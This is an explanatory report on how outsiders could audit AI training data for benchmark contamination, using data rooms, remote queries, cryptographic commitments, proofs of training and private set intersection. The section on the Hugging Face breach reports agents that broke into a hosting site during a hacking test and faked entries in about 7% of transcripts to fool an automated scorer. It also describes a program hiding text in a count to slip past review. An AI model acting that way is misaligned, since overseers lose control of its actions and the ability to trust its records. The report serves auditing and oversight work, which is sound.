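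Attackers could also search the data for credentials. The public datasets that Ayrey describes contained 349 working access tokens for GitHub, and 223 of them allowed changes to the owner's code. Some belonged to people who work on widely used software, so an attacker could have used them to tamper with that software. Developers can reduce this risk by scanning for credentials and deleting them before an audit.

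Hattingh points out that outsiders could use a list of a model's training sources to assess the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants text that makes a model behave unsafely. But the list would also show an attacker where to plant the text.

Privacy, copyright and trade secrets are good reasons not to publish a searchable copy of all the training data, but weaker reasons to refuse a vetted auditor, especially one whose queries go through an interface that the developer controls, as the NTIA suggests. Some risk remains, because each additional person with access increases the chance of a leak.

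### The evaluator's secrets

The evaluator may also need to keep its test questions private. Checking whether a private test has leaked into the training data requires comparing the two. If the evaluator shares the questions, the developer could train its next model on them. Giving the evaluator the training data instead raises all of the developer's own objections to sharing it.

The evaluator could send the developer a coded fingerprint of every run of 13 words in the test, and the developer would look for matches among fingerprints computed the same way from its own data. A match would reveal only wording that the developer already had, but the developer could also uncover a short or predictable phrase by guessing it and comparing fingerprints. A cryptographic method called private set intersection gives stronger protection. However, the search would miss reworded questions because their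 fingerprints differ. To find those, the evaluator would have to send vectors that represent the meaning of each question, and the developer might be able to infer from them what the test is about.

The developer and the evaluator could instead give an auditor they both trust access to the training data and the test. The auditor would hold both sides' secrets, and would need to be independent of both the developer and the organisation that sells or promotes the test. Alternatively, the evaluator could wait to reveal the questions until it is ready to retire the test, when revealing them would do no harm, but the result may then come a year after the developer's announcement.

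Reporting the result can also spoil the test, because a developer who sees which training documents matched learns the questions. But if the auditor gives only a total, the developer can't check the finding or remove the documents. The consortium behind Soofi S corrected its dataset after outsiders pointed to the reworded GPQA questions in it. An evaluator with a private test would have to reveal at least some of its questions to get the same response.

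## Secure data rooms and remote queries

A developer can let an auditor search its training data without giving away a copy. In a secure data room, the auditor reads and searches the data in a place the developer controls, and leaves with only approved notes and results. With a remote query, the auditor writes a program, the developer runs it on the data, and the auditor gets the output without ever seeing the data.

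### Inside a data room

A check in a data room might go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree in writing on the question, the datasets and the people who will do the work.
2. The developer puts the data on a computer with no internet connection, or on a locked-down virtual machine that the auditor logs into from elsewhere.
3. The auditor brings in search tools and test items, and the developer scans them for malicious code.
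4. The auditor searches, reads the matches and adjusts the search, while software logs every file opened and every command.
5. The auditor writes up the results in the room. Someone checks them for text that should not leave, and then releases them.

The main advantage of a secure data room is that it allows the fourth step. An auditor who finds the bakery version of the ball question will think to search for ice-cream flavours and coins too.

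Charnock and colleagues list further controls used in other industries, such as accounts that expire after an agreed period, escorts for visitors, and access limited to the files each person needs. These controls protect some secrets better than others. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, distinguishes diffuse secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from concentrated ones, which fit into a few sentences.

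The secret in training text is mostly spread across the whole dataset, so a data room can protect it by limiting how much data leaves. At about 4 bytes per token, PaLM's 780 billion tokens come to roughly 3 terabytes, and copying them all at one megabyte a day would take more than 8,000 years. This limit doesn't protect short secrets, such as the name of an unusual data source, because an auditor can remember them. Apollo notes that the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

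### A remote query on 200,000 documents

In about 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, and EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, tried out the remote design. EleutherAI played the developer and kept a dataset on its own servers. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how the evaluator worked through PySyft, OpenMined's software:

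1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a program to search the real data and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI received the program for review and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, without the documents themselves.

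The review in step 3 matters because a program can hide text in an ordinary-looking result. For example, a "count" of 1,905 matches could encode the letters S and E, the 19th and 5th in the alphabet.

The dataset had more than 200,000 documents. Most came from the web, and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied a non-public set with a lot of material on the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which stood in for more dangerous pathogens. The evaluator searched by TF-IDF, which ranks a document highly if a search word appears often in it but in few other documents. A common version multiplies the number of times the word appears in the document by a weight, log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word found in 20 of 200,000 documents gets a weight of about 9.2, and a word found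 in all of them gets 0.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| influenza | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| RSV | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. For RSV, the figures imply that the search returned about 60 documents, 6 or 7 of them relevant, and missed about 4 other relevant ones. OpenMined thinks "subtilis" did better because people write it in fewer ways.

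The demonstration shows that the procedure works. The search was deliberately simple. EleutherAI says the aim was to find out whether the agents were in the data at all, which doesn't require finding every document.

### Why a recall of 0.6 cannot certify absence

A search with a recall of 60% can easily show that a subject is present, because it only has to find one of many documents, but it is much worse at showing that a single document is absent. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the data contains one draft of a proof or none. If the draft is there, the search misses it 40% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the draft is there is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1), or 29%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a recall of about 95%.

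An auditor checking a score claim can tolerate more misses, because they only need to estimate how many questions leaked. If a search with a recall of 0.6 finds 30 leaked questions, there were probably about 50. If four or more questions leaked, the chance that the search finds none is less than 3% (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026), provided the misses are independent, which they often aren't. Many of the documents that the demonstration missed were pages about products and reagents, and a search that can't recognise Bengali translations of a benchmark would miss all of them.

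OpenMined and EleutherAI knew the recall only because they knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody knows that, so the auditor has to measure recall another way. OpenMined recommends testing the search before sending it. The auditor could also have someone plant reworded test questions in the copy of the data to be searched, and count how many the search finds. If 100 are planted and the search finds them all, its recall for questions like those is probably at least 97%, since a search that misses 3% would find all 100 only about 5% of the time.

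A remote auditor also can't easily tell why its program missed something. OpenMined suggests that the developer release small samples to help with this, which makes the arrangement a little more like a data room. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the program on the promised dataset. OpenMined leaves the problem of verifying this for future work.

### The Five Safes

Statistical offices have used both designs for decades to let researchers analyse tax and census records, and drug companies give outsiders remote access to patient data from clinical trials. Many such arrangements follow the Five Safes, a checklist that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. Applied to training data, it might look like this:

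| Control | Data room | Remote query |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects: is the purpose acceptable? | A written claim to check | The same, and the developer reads each program |
| Safe people: can the users be trusted? | Vetting, confidentiality agreements, limits on working for rivals | Vetting, though the users see much less |
| Safe settings: can the data get out? | Offline computer, activity logs | Data stays on the developer's servers |
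| Safe data: how harmful are the contents? | Developer removes passwords and, where possible, names | The same, plus mock data for testing |
| Safe outputs: do the results reveal too much? | Someone checks notes before they leave | Someone checks results before release |

The controls can compensate for each other. An auditor who sees raw conversations needs stricter vetting than one who gets a single number. But removing material to make the data safe can also remove the evidence. If a developer deletes all user conversations before the search, the search can't show whether a mathematician's draft was among them.

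The checklist protects the data but does little to protect the auditor's independence. In official statistics, the person checking the outputs seldom cares whether the researcher found that wages rose or fell. A developer cares a great deal whether the auditor found its benchmark in the training data, so it shouldn't decide alone what leaves the room. The output checker should be able to remove a name or a passage of text, but not a result.

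### Inspections in copyright cases

Lawyers suing for copyright infringement have probably looked more closely at commercial training data than any auditor. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed on an inspection protocol. OpenAI made training data available at its San Francisco office on a secured computer without internet access. The authors' representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

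In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, the newspapers' team searched the data on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers said the team had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and original file names, so the team could no longer use it to tell where the newspapers' articles had gone into the models. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI replied that the problem was caused by a change the newspapers had requested to the machine, and that it didn't think any files were lost.

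Whoever was at fault, the company under inspection held the only full copy of the inspectors' work. A neutral party could have kept an encrypted backup without giving anyone else access to the training data.

The later dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations was partly about which kind of access the newspapers should have. OpenAI offered to search the conversations itself and hand over the relevant ones. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered it to produce all of them with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations that did not reproduce any articles could also be relevant, because OpenAI's fair-use defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. An auditor has a similar reason to ask for some of the text that a search excluded, especially text just below the cutoff, because reading it shows what the search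 misses.

These inspections are of little use for checking novelty claims because of protective orders. If the newspapers' experts had found a benchmark's answers while searching for news articles, they could not simply have published the finding.

### Access through a regulator

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for non-public data held by very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research has to concern risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, and the researchers have to be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A national regulator vets the researchers, sends the company a reasoned request, and can require the researchers to work in a secure environment.

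A company can object that access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. The Act is a poor route to a model's training data, because a doubtful claim about a theorem is unlikely to be the kind of risk to society it covers. But it is a useful precedent for novelty audits, because neither the company nor the researcher makes the final decision.

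### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

AI companies gave outsiders more access in 2026 than before, mostly to investigate safety. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices. The researchers had six days there and seven agreed questions to answer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research says the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers also could not query the main model involved.

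The researchers could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others. The public report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers can't judge a redaction they don't know about.

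The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had put the datasets together and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they reported gaps. An auditor of training data should expect similar gaps and plan for more than one visit. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less than a week.

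METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It says it needs good working relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The inquiry also found that agents' logs can be unreliable evidence. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale. An investigator who traces a proof through agents' logs, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute, would need to check the logs against records the agents could not change.

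### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and has access closer to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring in such evaluators.

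In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations call for evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. They accept redactions that protect things such as intellectual property and privacy, but only through a process with a time limit.

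Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had publicly promised them editorial freedom. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch them at work and barring them from working at two companies at once.

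*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that it let evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

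One of Reuters' sources said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The overlap is greater in a novelty audit because the findings are about the training data itself, so reporting that a model trained on a particular textbook also discloses a trade secret.

Evaluators' access has varied by company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun using its internal tools and systems with nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the resulting risk analysis.

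OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, including whether training encourages this. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception.

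Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. Apollo's and Transluce's assignments are about the models' behaviour, so neither is likely to settle whether a capability was new. But OpenAI has already cleared six outsiders to study its training, and it could give them a list of test questions to search for.

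### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research's proposal for training-run assessments comes closest to what a novelty audit needs. Apollo wants third parties to examine fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in three ways, each of which could help check a novelty claim.

Checkpoint evaluations test the model at different points in training, which could show when a skill appeared. If the score on a benchmark jumped between two checkpoints, an auditor would know to look first at the data the model was trained on between them.

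Data inspections cover the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the model's attempts at them. To limit the risk, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two similar checkpoints that behave differently. For a novelty claim, this limited data could include the practice problems that caused a sudden gain. It could also mislead inspectors, because a few late examples may bring out a skill that the model learned in pretraining.

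In another version, the evaluator sends instructions for a language model that grades the training data, and the developer returns only the scores. Apollo expects evaluators would still need to see some raw data, such as the highest-scoring examples, to improve the instructions.

**Process reviews** examine the developer's decisions, such as when and why it went back to an earlier checkpoint or added a dataset. A complete record of these decisions could reveal that a developer tested 20 versions of a model on a benchmark and kept the best one, which a search of the data can't show. This kind of selection was one of the worries about FrontierMath.

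Apollo wants these assessments as a way to detect scheming, and it plans to carry them out itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Its argument about the burden on developers is still reasonable. Outsiders can do much of the work during training, so the assessments need not delay a release.

### What more access buys

Some experimental evidence suggests that access to data helps auditors. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data. The study doesn't show how much the data contributed, because those teams also had the weights. One team's failure is also weak evidence that querying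 alone can't work.

Goyal and colleagues studied the trade-off more systematically. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor network was. The "data" in their title means queries. They left varying access to the training data for future work.

The most useful resource depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Another task was to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than guessing (AUC of about 0.50), however many queries it made, and improved only with access to the model's raw score and internal activity.

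The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters:

| What the auditor could see | Labelled conversations | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities at most | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| Plus one internal layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| Plus one internal layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Seeing one layer helped the auditor more than having 30 times as many conversations, but seeing more layers added almost nothing. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on, and more access sometimes made performance on these lies worse. Results from one audit task may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to searches of training data.

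A similar trade is possible for a claim about a benchmark score, because evaluators can test the model on new questions instead of searching its training data. It is hardly possible for a claim about where a proof came from.

### A protocol for one benchmark claim

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 82% on a public benchmark of 500 questions and says it kept the questions out of the training data. The audit could combine remote queries for searching with a data room for reading the matches:

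1. **Fix the claim.** The developer and the auditor agree on what counts as a semantic duplicate, with worked examples, before anyone runs a search.
2. **List the data.** The developer lists every dataset by training stage, including reinforcement-learning tasks and user conversations.
3. **Plant test documents.** The benchmark's author writes 100 extra questions and a reworded version of each, some in other languages. An engineer who takes no other part in the audit hides the reworded versions in the searchable copy of the data.
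4. **Run the queries.** The auditor searches for all 600 questions by 13-grams and by embeddings. The search covers all the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and as much of the pretraining text as the budget allows. Each query returns the 100 closest matches per question to the data room.
5. **Read the matches.** That makes up to 60,000 pairs for each query, so a language model sorts them first. People read the pairs it flags and a random sample of those it rejects.
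6. **Publish the result.** The report gives the share of each dataset searched, the share of planted questions found, and the number of real questions with exact or reworded matches at each stage. It also lists any query that the developer refused to run.

If the search finds 90 of the 100 planted questions and matches for 27 of the real ones, about 30 real questions probably leaked. At worst, the model answered all 30 correctly only because of the leak, and its score without them would have been 76%. This assumes that the search covered all the data and that the leaked questions did not help the model answer the others, the way they did with the murder mysteries. Giving the model new questions would test the second assumption.

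| Party | What it sees | What it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Queries and draft report | Release of training text, source names and personal data |
| Auditor | Full list of datasets and all matches, in the room | Use of its name on a report it considers misleading |
| Benchmark's author | Planted questions and published results | Nothing |
| Referee chosen by both sides | Any disputed passage | A redaction that would hide a result |

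The developer gets ten working days to propose redactions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but delaying a report of contamination only leaves an inflated score in place longer.

The agreement also has to cover what happens if the developer pulls out. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR showed companies a draft a week before publication, for notice and not approval, but also offered them a "silent exit option". If developers could leave a novelty audit without disclosure, those with bad results would tend to leave, and the published audits would make contamination look rarer than it is. The auditor should therefore announce the audit before running the first query and disclose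 any withdrawal by the developer.

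## Proving that the data inspected is the data used

An auditor can search a dataset thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model, because the developer may have supplied the wrong dataset or an incomplete one. OpenMined's remote-query demonstration left this problem unsolved, and any audit that relies on the developer's own list of datasets has the same weakness.

The developer has to show that nobody has altered the data since training, and that it trained the model on this data and no other. Ruling out later changes takes little effort, but showing that no other data was used is much harder, and researchers have only partly managed it so far.

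### Fixing the data with a commitment

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to a dataset by publishing its hash, and anyone who later receives the data can hash it and check that the result matches.

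*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) states that a commitment must be binding, so that the developer cannot later present different data, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash does not hide data that a rival can guess, because the rival can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. The developer therefore adds a random number, or nonce, to the data before hashing, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes.

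With one hash for the whole dataset, the developer would have to hand over everything to prove that a single file belonged to it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the data consists of four files, containing web pages, books, code and a contractor's exercises:

1. The developer hashes each file with its own nonce, which gives the hashes A, B, C and D.
2. It joins A to B and hashes the result to get E, then does the same with C and D to get F.
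3. It joins E to F, hashes the result to get R, the root of the tree, and publishes R.

Six months later, an auditor wants to confirm that the code file was in the dataset. The developer provides the file, its nonce, and the hashes D and E. The auditor hashes the file with its nonce to get C, combines C with D to get F, and combines E with F. If the result is R, the file belongs to the committed dataset, and the auditor has learned nothing about the contents of the other three files. If the developer had swapped the file, both C and the final result would be different. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the dataset, to about 20 for a million files and 30 for a billion.

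Developers can record provenance with the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each entry in the tree includes the item's source, licence and a hash of how the developer processed it, so nobody can later relabel a contractor's exercises as web text.

The date on which the developer publishes the root also matters, because a developer that has already seen the test questions could delete the matching documents and commit to what remains. If it publishes the root before the tests exist, it cannot tailor the data to them, nor can it delete a mathematician's draft after a dispute begins. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests putting the root in an append-only log, where nobody can replace it.

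A commitment to a dataset does not show that the developer trained on it, or trained only on it. The developer could commit to four files and train on five. It could also train on a copy of the data that contains the benchmark and commit to a copy that does not.

### Re-running parts of the training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to find a way for a developer to prove which data a model was trained on, which they call a proof-of-training-data. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and gives them to the auditor, along with the training code, the data and the order in which it was used. The auditor then makes three kinds of check.

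One check requires the developer to combine the hashes of all the training items into a seed for a random number generator, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset changes the seed, and therefore both the starting weights and the order. This makes it impractical to invent a clean dataset afterwards that would have led to the same model.

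Another check uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just read. For an item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.2. If an item's loss falls from 3.2 to 3.0 during one segment of training, its score rises from 0 to 0.2. On average, items' scores should rise most during the segment listed for them in the log. The auditor tests about 1% of the data this way.

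The most reliable check is to retrain. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the logged data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two will differ slightly because of random variation in the hardware, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the auditor does it only for segments of the training run that look suspicious and a few random ones.

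Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also found the memorization effect in models with up to 1 billion parameters. The checks other than retraining used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Retraining one of the 18 segments would add about 5.6%.

The checks caught developers who joined two training runs together, faked checkpoints by averaging real ones, or skipped as little as 5% of the data they claimed to have used. Secret additions to the data were harder to catch. The memorization check can't find them, because the auditor doesn't know which items to test. Retraining revealed an addition of 5% to one segment, but that was about 25 million tokens, 250 times the size of a 500-question benchmark of 100,000 tokens.

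Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss modest additions to a few segments. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. These are serious gaps for a novelty claim, because a small file is enough to contaminate a score.

### Recording every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update to the model instead of saving occasional checkpoints. A program alongside the training hashes each batch of data, fingerprints the weights before and after the update, and signs the record. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. An auditor can use the finished record to check whether an exact run of tokens was in the data, without receiving the data.

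In Liu and Sharma's experiments, this method reliably detected added data, while Choi and colleagues' statistical check did not. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These measurements covered 100 million tokens, far fewer than a full training run uses.

If the program repeats a share *p* of the updates, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false ones is

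1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* at 1%, a developer that slips one test question into each of 500 updates has a 99% chance of being caught. But all 500 questions would fit into a single batch of the size Choi and colleagues used, and the chance of catching one false update is only 1%. Even if the developer trained on that batch ten times, the chance would be under 10%. Liu and Sharma chose 1% with data poisoning in mind. To detect contamination, an auditor should ask for a much higher rate, at least in fine-tuning, where there is less training to repeat.

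The auditor also has to trust the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter the program, and they scramble its code to make doing so difficult. That assumption is weak if the developer has a strong reason to cheat.

### Secure hardware

Three other methods need less trust in the developer or reveal less of its data.

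| Method | Inputs | Output | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by secure hardware | Training program, committed data, starting weights | Trained weights and a signed statement of how the program produced them | The chip maker, the program, and that nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The same | Committed weights and a proof that anyone can check | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
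| Private set intersection | The developer's data and the evaluator's test, both secret | The matching items, or only their number | That both sides entered their real data |

Secure hardware isolates a program and its data, even from the operator of the machine. When the program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs) each provide a signed report and encrypt what they send each other. If the training program also hashes the data it reads and the weights it produces, a signed report containing those hashes can link a particular dataset to a particular model.

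According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), running a model on secure hardware slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one by almost nothing. Training may slow down more, because the chips have to exchange more data. Many machines have secure hardware only in the main processor, which is often too slow for training a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gets around this by sending the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs and repeating a random sample of them on the secure processor.

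Cloud customers use secure hardware to protect their data from the company that runs the machines. In a novelty audit, that company may be the one under investigation, and it has unlimited, unsupervised access to the chips. Training on another company's cloud would reduce the risk of tampering. Someone independent also has to read the training program, because a valid signature shows which program ran but not what it does.

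### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), the statement is that the developer trained the model correctly on a committed dataset. To prove this, the developer turns the training calculation into equations, commits to the values in them and answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

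A small example shows how a random challenge can catch an error without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a developer multiplies two matrices, written here row by row:

(1 2 / 3 4) × (2 0 / 1 3) = (4 6 / 10 13)

The last number in the developer's answer should be 12. The auditor picks a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplies it by the second matrix to get (2, 7), then by the first to get (16, 34). Multiplying the same vector by the developer's answer gives (16, 36), so the answer is wrong. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. Zero-knowledge systems use related checks, with added cryptography so that the auditor never sees the matrices.

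Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of fine-tuning for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters at 122 to 249 seconds per training step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one GPU.

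Proofs that cover all of a model's weights have worked only for much smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports 6 seconds for a similar task when a trusted auditor repeats the training instead.

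Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. Their system proves only that a model gets a certain score on text the auditor chose after the developer committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds. This prevents the developer from adjusting the model after seeing the text, but it doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

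Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They propose a design for proving the pretraining of the largest models, and they think it would slow training by less than 10%. They estimate that a working demonstration would take about three years and list 13 open problems, so no developer can use the design to support a claim today.

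These proofs can also expose trade secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proofs hide the data and the model but usually reveal the training procedure. Peigné and colleagues' design would keep the procedure private as well.

### Comparing a secret test with secret data

Private set intersection finds the items that two secret lists have in common. One version works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order.

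Suppose an evaluator has two test questions with the hashes 2 and 4, and a developer has two texts with the hashes 2 and 3. Each side picks a secret power, and after raising a number to that power, keeps only the remainder from dividing by 23. The evaluator raises its hashes to the power 3 and sends the results, 8 and 18. The developer raises these to its own power, 5, and returns 16 and 3. The developer also raises its own hashes to the power 5 and sends the results, 9 and 13, which the evaluator raises to the power 3 to get 16 and 12. The number 16 is in both final lists, so the two sides have one item in common. If the developer shuffles its results before returning them, the evaluator learns how many questions match but not which ones. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work backwards to the other's hashes.

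Newer protocols are fast. *Labeled Private Set Intersection From Distributed Point Function* (2025) reports comparing one item with a list of 16.8 million in 1.19 seconds. In *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026), 15 parties with about a million items each found their common items in about four seconds. The largest scale among these methods is a billion items, according to the title of *Scaling Private Set Intersection to Billion-Element Sets* (2014). PaLM's training data would contain roughly 600 times that many runs of 13 words, although a developer could split the work among many machines.

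Rewording is a bigger problem than size. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) finds near matches between lists of vectors, but its tests used at most 65,536 vectors with 16 numbers each. Vectors that represent a text's meaning usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers. For a search by meaning, it would be more practical to put the test and the training data into secure hardware, run a search program that both sides have approved, and release only the result.

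Even the number of matches can reveal which items are in the other list. *AnonPSI* (2023) explains how someone can work this out, most simply by submitting one item at a time. The developer therefore has to limit queries here too.

Private set intersection also doesn't show whether the developer entered its real training data. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) tries to solve this by combining private set intersection with a zero-knowledge proof of training. In Sharma's example, a bank commits to its customer records, and a company proves how it trained a model and which of its training records came from the bank. The auditor sees neither dataset. A benchmark's creator could use the same method in place of the bank.

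So far this method works only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models. It also uses separate commitments for the proof of training and the comparison, and nothing yet guarantees that both contain the same data. A dishonest company could still train on one dataset and submit another for comparison, which the method was meant to prevent.

### What a clean training record can miss

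Even a perfect record of one training run leaves out what happened before it. A developer could train a model on a benchmark, then use its weights to start a new run on clean data. Every update in the new run would pass inspection, although the model had already learned the answers. Choi and colleagues' seed prevents this for a model trained from scratch, because the starting weights must be derived from the committed data. But fine-tuning normally starts from an existing model, and Liu and Sharma's auditor simply receives the starting weights.

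In *OVIG* (2026), the model's owner publishes commitments to both the dataset and the starting model before training. This fixes which model the owner started with, but doesn't show what that model had already learned. To check that, the auditor needs a record of every earlier training run, back to one that started from random weights. If the owner built on another company's model, those records may not be available.

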